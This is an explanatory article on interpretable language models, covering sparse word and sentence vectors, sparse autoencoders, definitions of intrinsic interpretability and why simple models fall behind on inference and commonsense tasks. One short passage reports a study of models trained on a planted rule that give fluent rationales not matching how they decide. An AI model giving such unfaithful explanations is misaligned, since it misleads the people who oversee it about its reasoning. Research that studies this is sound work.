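# Interpretable NLP models that match the performance of large pretrained language models

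## What counts as an interpretable language model

An interpretable language model is a computer model of text that computes its answers using parts people can read, so that changing those parts changes the answers. Such models are a minority in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that work with human language. Large pretrained language models lead on nearly every task in the field, but people cannot directly read how they reach their answers. Since about 2012, researchers have tried to build models that people can read and that are just as accurate. How far they have succeeded depends a good deal on how one defines "read" and "just as accurate".

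### How a large language model works

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. A toy model with a four-word vocabulary gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one of these words, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

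The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a chain of layers, and the model turns the last vector into a prediction (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). Nearly all current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (*What Do Large Language Models Know?*, 2025). The attention part mixes in information from elsewhere in the text. For each token, the model computes a "relevance score" (*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026) for every earlier token, then adds up the contents of those tokens in proportion to their scores. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, using many units called neurons. The stored numbers that determine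 all these operations are the model's weights, or parameters.

After the last layer, the model has one vector, h, that summarizes the text so far. It also stores a vector, w, for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying h and w entry by entry and adding the products gives that token's score, called its logit. In the textbook example, the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For "all", e to the power 1.2 is about 3.32 and the total is about 7.49, so the probability is about 0.44.

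Every step in a large language model's computation is ordinary arithmetic, but people can't follow the computation because it has too many steps and nobody gave any of the numbers a meaning. For example, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them on each token.

The weights come from pretraining. A training program runs the model over a huge body of text (33 trillion tokens for the DeepSeek model) and at each position computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82, and a higher probability gives a lower loss. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that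 comes next. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a variant of this method used to train BERT, a 2018 Google model that many of the readable designs start from or compete with. The program hides a word in the middle of a passage, and the model predicts it from the words on both sides.

Several methods adapt a pretrained model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, and is the usual way to make a classifier out of a model like BERT. Instruction tuning continues the training on a broad mixture of requests and good responses. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user classifies a sentence by entering 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next word.

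### Two tasks that need more than word matching

Sentiment is fairly easy for a readable model to classify, because a few words often determine it. Two other tasks have been much harder.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," an example from the instructions, a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)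 or "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The neutral sentence repeats "are running" from the caption, while the entailed one repeats only "are", so a model that counted matching words would wrongly favor the neutral one. On the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had others check, a single annotator's label matched the majority label 89% of the time.

Commonsense question answering requires everyday knowledge that the question does not state. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of it, with 12,247 questions and five possible answers to each. One question asks where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the choices are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. A person sees at once that water has to fall into an upright cup and that the sunny day rules out rain, though the question states neither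 fact. The wrong answers are deliberately close to the right one. Talmor and colleagues took a concept such as "river" from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, along with three things that bear the same relation to it (a waterfall, a bridge and a valley are all places on a river), and asked workers to write a question that only one of the three would answer. They also point out that people seldom write such knowledge down because it is so obvious. A small model trained only on the questions therefore has little chance of learning it, while a model pretrained on trillions of tokens has a much better chance.

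### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Most work on understanding language models explains a trained model without changing it. Some of these post-hoc methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Others examine the model's internal vectors. For example, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as a sentence's tense from those vectors.

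In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a model "intrinsically" interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe fails this test because removing it leaves the model's output unchanged. If a probe can detect tense, for example, the model contains that information but may never use it. A concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which the prediction has to pass, meets the test because turning down the value for a concept such as "sports" changes the answer.

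Written reasoning is a trickier case because it can make a model look easy to understand even when the reasoning is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what the model actually computed. *Pando* (2026) describes an experiment with models trained to decide by a planted rule and, in one condition, to give a rationale that does not match the rule. Such a model might base its decision on a logging setting but give a fluent, plausible explanation that cites the user's tool access.

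Lying on the path can't be enough by itself, though, because all 1.6 trillion weights of the DeepSeek model lie on the path too. The parts must also mean something to a person, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, spell out what that takes. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds readable language models, so the definition suits their product, but it is the most exact one on offer. It has five conditions:

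- nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output;
- agreement: the explanation predicts, to within a stated tolerance, how far a logit will move when someone changes one of those variables;
- validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind, so that its response is not a wild extrapolation;
- interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate;
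- coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model's makers report the remainder.

A model can meet the first three criteria and still be misleading. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender, a problem researchers call leakage. The explanation correctly reports the size of the variable's effect on the answer, but the label omits gender, which contributes to that effect. Madsen and colleagues also state that a model can satisfy their definition without being understandable as a whole.

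### Does readability cost accuracy?

The best-known case for giving up on post-hoc explanation is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), where a "black box" is an opaque model. Rudin first argues that if an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, it would be that model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. So every explanation of a truly opaque model is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know which 10%.

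Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may not help much, because it can get the model's reasons wrong. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Many such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

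Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models in many fields. Finite data usually allow a large set of models that predict about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Finding that model may be difficult, because the search is often computationally hard and requires people who know the subject. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) treats this last requirement as a trade-off between interpretability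 and specialist labour.

Many researchers disagree. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability. Some recent results favour opaque models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, while a readable one, which adds up a separate curve for each input variable, reached 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The paper concludes that using an opaque model with explanations keeps the accuracy and gives up little insight. But it judges explanations by how well one can predict from them, and the explanation in Rudin's race example predicts well even though it is false.

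The more serious problem for language is that Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age and number of arrests. The 300th number in a token's vector has no such meaning. Rudin grants that deep learning made major gains on images, but points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and are roughly as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. This is encouraging, but it only shows what is possible for images. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a wider gap between interpretable and opaque models where the data have many dimensions and the patterns are subtle, which is a fair description of text. Gao and colleagues write that models transparent by construction historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. People therefore have to find out whether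 the set of good language models contains a readable one by trying to build it.

### Four places for zeros

Most attempts to build an interpretable language model rely on sparsity, which means that most of the values in some part of the model are zero. Rudin argues that sparsity helps because a person can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The standard method is to train the model to minimise its error plus a penalty, λ, for each term it uses. If λ is 0.01, an extra term must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

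In a table the terms are columns or rules. A language model offers four places to put the zeros:

- the vector for a word or text, so that a reader has only a few non-zero entries to name;
- the input, where the model selects a few words and bases its prediction on those alone;
- the neurons, most of which then stay at zero on any given text;
- the weights, most of which are then zero for every text, leaving few connections to trace.

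Sparsity does not guarantee that a model's parts are meaningful. A neuron that is rarely active may still respond to several unrelated things, partly because networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions (superposition). Engineers also often make models sparse for reasons other than interpretability. The DeepSeek model uses only about 3% of its 1.6 trillion weights on each token, which greatly reduces computation, but the 49 billion weights it uses are no easier to interpret than the full set.

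### Two questions for every claim

When a readable model is said to match an opaque one, it helps to check first whether the two had equal data and equal compute, meaning the total arithmetic used in training. Unequal comparisons can mislead in either direction. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blaming the difference on interpretability. Madsen and colleagues report that their model, Steerling-8B, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had roughly 2 to 16 times more training compute. Readability and less training may each explain part of that gap, and the comparison can't separate them. Researchers can separate them by training the same network with and without its readable part on the same budget. They may also match models on loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable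 circuits* (2025) did this and found that the parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in models with few connections than in ordinary models of comparable loss. That comparison measures the gain in readability but not the extra compute needed to achieve it.

Models also differ in how much of their computation a person can read. At one end, only the last layer is readable. Steerling-8B is close to this, because its concepts sit in a module between the main network and the final scores. That module has 4% of the parameters, and the explanation does not cover how the main network arrives at the concepts. Many designs also let some information bypass the readable part to protect accuracy, and Gao and colleagues still count these as interpretable. At the other end, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for an explanation of every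 weight. In networks where training had forced most weights to zero, it found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights.

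## Sparse word and sentence vectors, 2012 to 2021

The earliest attempts to build interpretable language models made the vectors for single words sparse, meaning that most of the numbers in them are zero. Before BERT, many NLP systems started from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, usually of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Word2vec trains a small network to predict the few words around a given word, then keeps the network's middle layer as the word vectors, as Templeton (2020) explains in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Directions also carry meaning. For example, adding "woman" to "king" and subtracting "man" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

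### Why dense vectors are hard to read

The individual numbers in GloVe word vectors mean very little. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) examined one of the dimensions with the largest values for "mathematics". The other words that scored highly on it were "intelligence", "government", "foreign" and "security". The dimension was also among the largest for "internet".

Nothing in the training of word vectors lines up a dimension with a concept. Rotating all the vectors together changes their numbers but preserves every distance and angle between them, so the rotated vectors predict neighbouring words just as well.

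Sparse, non-negative vectors were meant to fix this. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a thing, people name a few typical ones. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. A vector modeled on these lists would have few non-zero entries, none of them negative, so each entry would measure how strongly a property is present and no property could cancel another. In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell built the first well-known vectors of this kind, which they called non-negative sparse embeddings. They factored a large table of how often words occur together into two smaller tables, one of which held a sparse, non-negative vector for each word.

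### Choosing which values to keep

Later designs mostly started from finished dense vectors and rewrote them by sparse coding. The computer learns a dictionary D, a set of directions that usually outnumber the original dimensions, and describes each word's dense vector x as a mixture of a few of them. The list of amounts, a, becomes the word's new vector. Ideally the computer would minimise

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₀

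The first term is the reconstruction error, half the squared distance between the original vector and the mixture. In the second term, ‖a‖₀ is the L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries in a, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Nobody can minimise this exactly at a useful size. Finding the best values is easy once the non-zero entries have been chosen, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 dimensions out of 1,000. Checking a billion of them per second would take about eight million years for one word. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, doesn't help either, because small changes to a non-zero entry, such as from 0.30 to 0.29, don't change the number of non-zero entries and so don't show which way to move.

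The usual substitute is the L1 norm, ‖a‖₁, the sum of the entries' absolute values. It falls steadily as an entry approaches zero, which gives the training something to follow. It also has a side effect that is easiest to see when the directions are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length 1), because each entry can then be worked out separately. If c is the value that would reconstruct the original perfectly, the computer minimises ½(c − a)² + λ|a|. Suppose λ is 0.2:

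- When c is 1.0, the best a is 0.8. Raising a any further would add more to the penalty than it took off the error.
- When c is 0.15, the best a is 0. Even the first small step away from zero reduces the error at a rate of only 0.15, and costs 0.2.

The L1 penalty is meant to remove the 0.15, but it also cuts the 1.0 to 0.8. The L0 version would have left the 1.0 unchanged, because it adds the same 0.2 for a large entry as for a small one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a reader of L1-trained vectors will therefore systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

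Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which applied the same idea to the internal vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-4. They kept the dictionary and the choice of non-zero entries fixed, then recomputed the values of those entries to reconstruct the original vectors as closely as possible. The values rose on average after L1 training, but not after training with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

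Top-k needs no penalty, so a value of 1.0 stays 1.0. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to images using an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Their network computes all the entries of the code but uses only the k largest for the reconstruction. This replaces the search through 10²³ combinations with a single sort, and Makhzani and Frey proved that the sort finds the right entries if the directions overlap little enough. For 10 equal non-zero values, the proof has the strict requirement that no two directions overlap by more than 0.05, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1.

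### Dimensions that never activate

Top-k can also fail because a dimension that is never among the k largest gets no correction during training, so it can't improve enough to enter the top k. Makhzani and Frey saw this when they allowed only 15 active units on pictures of handwritten digits. In the first few passes, training assigned some units to groups of pictures, then strengthened those units and left the others "dead". To prevent this, they started with k at 100 and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training.

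Dead dimensions can force some of the live ones to cover several concepts. If 70% of a 32,000-direction dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 directions are left to cover all the concepts. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million directions, partly by adding a loss term that makes dead dimensions reconstruct what the live ones have missed.

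In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) traced much of the problem to input values that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one number in the input is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of +0.01 on that number adds 10 to a dimension on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The rest of the input hardly affects which dimensions are active, so many are dead before training begins. Subtracting the average input from every input removes the constant part. For AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, this cut the share of dimensions that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The problem is milder in language models, and Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary with no dead dimensions for every one they tried. This obstacle is therefore largely gone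 for text, but choosing what to keep is also difficult in models that select input words and in transformers that keep only their most active neurons.

### Longer vectors and the word-intrusion test

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used the L1 penalty to turn four sets of dense vectors into vectors 10 or 20 times as long, with 91% to 98% zeros. They also had to penalise large values in the dictionary D, because otherwise training could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of a and doubling every direction in D. They used an algorithm that sets an entry to zero whenever its average gradient is small, because ordinary gradient methods tend to leave tiny values where there should be exact zeros.

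Their sparse vectors beat the originals by an average of 4.2 points over seven tasks, including sentiment, question types and news topics. For GloVe vectors, sentiment accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.4%. Replacing every non-zero value with 1 raised the average slightly further.

Faruqui and colleagues used a word-intrusion test to find out whether people could interpret the dimensions. A judge sees five words. Four have the highest values on one dimension, and the fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but high on another. In one question, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and the intruder, "identity". If the dimension stands for something recognisable, the intruder is easy to spot. Guessing is right 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% accuracy on the dense vectors and 71% on the sparse ones.

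That is a real gain, but only for interpreting one dimension at a time. A 3,000-entry GloVe vector that is 91% zeros still has about 270 nonzero entries, nearly as many as the 300 in the original vector, so someone who wants to read a word's whole vector has almost as much to read as before.

### SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues aimed more directly at readable dimensions. SPINE is an autoencoder that turns a 300-number word vector into 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An activation function enforces the range by setting negative values to 0 and cutting anything above 1 down to 1. The loss has three parts:

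- reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction;
- average sparsity loss, which penalises a dimension whose average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15, by the square of the excess;
- partial sparsity loss, which adds a(1 − a) for each value a. This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and largest when a is 0.5.

The third part is needed because the second can't distinguish a dimension that is fully on for two of four words from one that is half on for all four. Both average 0.5, but only the first separates the words. Adding the third part made the vectors 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction loss. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a plain L1 penalty, but a penalty strong enough to give coherent dimensions made reconstruction worse. L1 also doesn't distinguish between one dimension that is zero for every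 word and two dimensions that are each zero for half the words.

The intrusion test used 300 dimensions drawn at random from each set of vectors and the majority answer of three online workers. The table gives these results and some of the task scores. All are percentages except word similarity, which is a rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| | GloVe | Faruqui, from GloVe | SPINE, from GloVe | word2vec | Faruqui, from word2vec | SPINE, from word2vec |
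|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| Sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Question type | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Noun-phrase structure | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

The workers scored close to chance on the dense vectors and were right about 70% of the time on SPINE's. The loss in accuracy was small and uneven. SPINE beat GloVe on six of the seven tasks but word2vec on only three. The comparison with Faruqui's vectors is less fair, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgement, whereas Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs for word similarity.

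SPINE also shows the trade-off within a single design. With 2,000 or more dimensions, the dimensions became easier to read, but task scores fell severely. In the extreme case of one dimension per word, anyone could read the vectors, but they would contain no information about how words relate to each other.

### Dimensions with names

With SPINE, a person still has to look at the top words of each dimension and guess what they have in common. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) avoids this by using a fixed dictionary instead of learning one. Its directions are the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus 11 grammatical directions such as "noun" and "past tense", so every dimension has a name from the start. The vector for "carbon" starts with 0.79 "nitrogen" and also includes 0.30 "fossil", 0.13 "wood" and 0.073 "greenhouse". Vectors in the sparser version have only about 20 non-zero entries,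 few enough for a person to read. Entries can be negative, though, and some make little sense. The vector for "tornado" contains 0.72 "hurricane" but also −0.097 "opium".

A person can read every step of a simple classifier trained on these vectors. Templeton trained one to tell good film reviews from bad, and its largest weights were −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible" and +150 for "fabulous". The 24th largest was +74 for "shall". The words that score highest on that dimension include "henceforth" and "herein", so it seems to represent a formal tone that angry reviewers seldom use, rather than the word it is named after.

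Using sparse vectors with 20 non-zero entries, the classifier got 86.5% of the film reviews right, compared with 85.4% for the original dense vectors. When Templeton turned the sparse vectors back into dense ones and trained on those, accuracy fell to 83.0%. A linear classifier on the rebuilt vectors can use nothing that was missing from the sparse ones, so the difference probably comes from the format rather than from sparse vectors holding the meaning better. About 3,000 inputs give the classifier ten times as many weights to adjust as 300 do. This may also explain part of the gain that Faruqui and colleagues reported.

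Accuracy on analogies such as the one with "king" and "queen" fell from 88% with the dense vectors to 20% with the sparse ones. Turning the sparse vectors back into dense ones raised it only to 33%, so most of the loss was due to reconstruction error. Templeton notes that sparse coding can give two similar dense vectors very different sparse ones, which may explain the rest.

In Templeton's intrusion test, people found the intruder 31% of the time with the dense vectors, 80% with the new ones and 84% when they also saw the dimension's name. Vectors made by Faruqui's method scored 77%, compared with 71% in the test by the method's inventors and between 28% and 42% in SPINE's. The tests used different starting vectors and different rules for picking words and dimensions, so intrusion scores can be compared only within the same test.

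### From words to sentences

A program can compute all these word vectors once and store them in a table. The classifiers then add up or average the vectors of the words in a text. That works for sentiment, but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, and natural language inference often depends on such differences.

Giving a sentence its own sparse vector is much harder, because sentences can express so many different things. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are already 100 million statements of the form noun, verb, noun, far too many to give each its own dimension. Separate dimensions for "dog", "man" and "bite" don't record who bit whom. Separate dimensions for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" would solve that problem, but they wouldn't record whether the cup or the plate is red in "a red cup and a blue plate".

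A network that reads a sentence in order can keep such information, though not in a form that people can read. Its vectors do become slightly sparse even when nothing in training encourages sparsity. In *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained a recurrent network on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. Frequent input words tended to concentrate the network's activity in fewer units. But Saphra and Lopez measured how unevenly the activity was spread, and an uneven vector can still have no zeros, so anyone who wants zeros has to impose them.

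Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, produced sparse sentence vectors with a recurrent autoencoder, which compresses a sentence into a vector and then tries to reconstruct the sentence from it. They trained it on image captions and lines from films. One version applied sparse coding to the finished dense vectors, another used top-k throughout training, and a third used sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros.

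To measure readability, they took the 10 sentences with the highest values on each dimension and computed their similarity to one another, using a distance between the meanings of their words. Scores closer to zero mean more coherent dimensions. On the captions, random pairs of sentences scored −3.12, the dense model −3.00, and both sparse coding and top-k −2.86 with 15 non-zero values. On the film lines, only top-k improved clearly on the dense model, from −1.85 to −1.76. Sparsemax did worse than the dense model on both datasets. The measure used no human judgments and did not capture some patterns that a person would see at once. For example, a dimension for captions that begin with "there is a" scored −3.47 because the measure excludes such common words.

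The best dimensions were easy to recognise, but even they left out a lot of information. One responded to captions in which something is "laying" on something else. Its top examples included a person on a couch, a man on a beach and a cat on a suitcase, so it captured the verb but not who was lying on what.

Trifonov and colleagues then tested the film-line vectors on other tasks:

| | Dense | Top-k, 15 values | Sparse coding, 15 values |
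|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (%) | 75.5 | 72.5 | 59.7 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Question type (%) | 77.6 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Sentiment, two classes (%) | 60.6 | 62.2 | 57.3 |
| Sentiment, five classes (%) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 23.9 |

Trifonov and colleagues acknowledge that even the dense model was weak by 2018 standards, so these figures show how sparsity affects a small model, not how good a sparse model could be.

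They give two reasons for the losses. First, 15 values carry less information than 500, so each dimension must represent a broad collection of traits. The top-k model often reconstructed a sentence with the right topic but the wrong details. Two cars became two buses, and an open box "containing four cucumbers" became one that "makes delicious doughnuts". In an inference task, swapping a car for a bus can change the answer. Second, training is harder because little information can pass through the sparse layer in either direction, and the network settles at a higher loss.

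Lost information can't fully explain the poor entailment results, because the top-k model scored 72.5% when it kept 15 values and only 70.3% when it kept 100. Sparse coding also generally garbled fewer sentences than top-k, yet did far worse on entailment. The pattern looks more like Templeton's results on analogies. Sparse vectors do fairly well when a classifier judges a single text, but badly when the task is to compare two vectors, as in natural language inference. This may be because two similar sentences can get quite different sets of non-zero entries.

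Sentence vectors are also harder to inspect than word vectors, even when they are equally sparse. A reader can check an entry in the vector for "carbon" by looking it up in a table. For a new sentence, a recurrent network computes the entries, and nobody can read how it does so.

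## Why simple models fell behind on inference and commonsense questions, 2015 to 2020

The sparse sentence vectors of 2018 did worst when a classifier had to compare two texts. Natural language inference and commonsense question answering both consist of such comparisons. Simple models kept up on these tasks at first but fell far behind between 2015 and 2020.

### The first scores

In 2015 Bowman and colleagues got their best result on SNLI, their collection of caption pairs, from a linear classifier. It adds up a weight for every feature of a pair and picks the label with the highest total. A few features measure how many words the two sentences share and how much their lengths differ. The others record each word and two-word phrase in the hypothesis, and many pairings of a word or phrase in the premise with one in the hypothesis. Anyone can look up a weight and see which feature it belongs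 to. For example, after training on only 100 pairs, one of the largest weights favoured entailment when the premise contained "playing" and the hypothesis contained "outside", because most of the photographs show outdoor scenes.

After training on the full set, this classifier got 78.2% of the test pairs right. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep information over longer stretches of text, got 77.6%.

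Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the next, harder benchmark, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They collected its 433,000 sentence pairs in much the same way as SNLI's, but took the premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Their simplest model adds up the word vectors in each sentence and passes the two sums to a small neural network, so it is only partly interpretable. It scored 80.6% on SNLI and 64.8% on MultiNLI.

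The table compares simple models with two kinds of opaque model. ESIM is a network that matches up the words of two texts, and only its word vectors are pretrained. RoBERTa, from 2019, has the same design as BERT but more pretraining. All figures are percentages.

| | Most common label or random guess | Simple model | ESIM | Early pretrained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 78.2 (linear classifier) | 86.7 | 89.9 (RoBERTa-large) | 89.0 |
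| MultiNLI | 36.5 | 64.8 (sums of word vectors) | 72.3 | 87.8 (RoBERTa-base) | 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 31.5 (bilinear model) | 32.8 | 55.9 (BERT-large) | 88.9 |

The RoBERTa scores come from runs in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026). For the two inference tests, the last column shows how often one annotator agreed with the majority. For CommonsenseQA, it shows how often the majority of five people chose the right answer.

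ESIM, an opaque network without pretraining, was hardly better than a simple model at commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, it beat the simple model by 1.3 points, and BERT beat ESIM by 23.1. On MultiNLI, ESIM beat the simple model by 7.5 points, and RoBERTa beat ESIM by 15.5.

A third test, on story endings, seems to favour readable models, but the models were given only the endings, without the stories. Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018) built *SoPa*, a classifier that uses 30 to 70 learned patterns. Each pattern matches short phrases and can skip a word or absorb an extra one. A person reads a pattern by listing the training phrases that match it best. The top matches for one were "five minutes", "four minutes", "final minutes", "first half-hour" and "fifteen minutes". A small neural network then turns the pattern scores into a label, and this step is harder to read. SoPa correctly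 identified 66.5% of endings as right or wrong, compared with 65.2% for an LSTM that reads in both directions and 62.2% for a linear classifier with fixed patterns of words and gaps. The models had to judge the endings by their style, so the result shows that right and wrong endings were written differently, but not that patterns can follow a story.

### Missing interactions

Some simple models can't do inference at all, however much data they get. Suppose a model gives the premise a score a, gives the hypothesis a score b, and predicts entailment if a + b is above some threshold t and contradiction if it is below. Every linear classifier has this form if each of its features comes from only one of the sentences. Now take two premises and two hypotheses about the same man:

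| | "he is asleep" | "he is awake" |
|---|---|---|
| "a man sleeps" | entailment | contradiction |
| "a man runs" | contradiction | entailment |

To get all four right, the model needs:

- a(sleeps) + b(asleep) > t
- a(runs) + b(awake) > t
- a(sleeps) + b(awake) < t
- a(runs) + b(asleep) < t

Adding the first two lines gives a(sleeps) + a(runs) + b(asleep) + b(awake) > 2t. Adding the last two gives the same sum < 2t. Both inequalities can't be true, so the model gets at most three of the four right.

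Giving each of the three labels its own score doesn't help. The entailment score minus the contradiction score is still one number from the premise plus one from the hypothesis, so the same proof applies with t = 0. The proof holds however the model computes a and b, so even a huge pretrained network would fail if it scored the two sentences separately and added the results.

The model needs features that depend on both sentences at once. The simplest is the number of shared words, but this count misses the connection between "sleeps" and "asleep" because they are different words. Bowman's classifier scored 50.4% with only the overlap and length features. Word-pair features get all four answers in the example right if "sleeps" with "asleep" and "runs" with "awake" each have a weight of +1 and the other two pairs each have −1, and a person can read all four weights.

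Classifiers that learn from word pairs, with one word from the premise and one from the hypothesis, have no training examples of most pairs. SNLI contains 37,026 different words, which makes nearly 1.4 billion possible pairs. An average premise has 14.1 words and punctuation marks and an average hypothesis has 8.3, so each example contains about 117 pairs and the whole training set about 64 million. Even if no pair occurred twice, about 95% of the possible pairs would be missing from the training set, and common pairs such as "a" with "the" occur many times. Bowman's classifier got 99.7% of its training examples right, over 20 points more than on the test set, which suggests that it had memorised many pairs that did not help with new sentences.

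Word pairs also leave out who did what to whom. One SNLI premise describes a man with padded arms being bitten by a German shepherd, and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". Every model that Bowman and colleagues analysed wrongly predicted entailment.

Dense word vectors reduce the number of weights. The bilinear model that Talmor and colleagues tried on CommonsenseQA averages the word vectors of the question into q and those of an answer into a, then computes the score qᵀWa, where W has one weight for each pairing of a number in q with a number in a. With 300-number vectors, that makes 90,000 weights instead of 10⁸, and what the model learns about "sprinter" carries over to "runner" because their vectors are similar. But a weight might now connect the 17th number of one vector to the 203rd of another, and neither number means anything to a person. The interactions in simple models could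 thus be readable or covered by the data, but not both. Named dimensions like Templeton's might offer a compromise, since about 3,000 of them make 9 million pairs that a person can name.

### Knowledge that the training set lacks

A model can compare two sentences properly and still lack the information needed to classify them. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a race car driver leaping from a burning car, and the hypothesis describes the driver escaping danger. Both the linear classifier and the LSTM wrongly labeled the pair "neutral". The correct label depends on the fact that burning cars are dangerous, which people rarely write in a photo caption.

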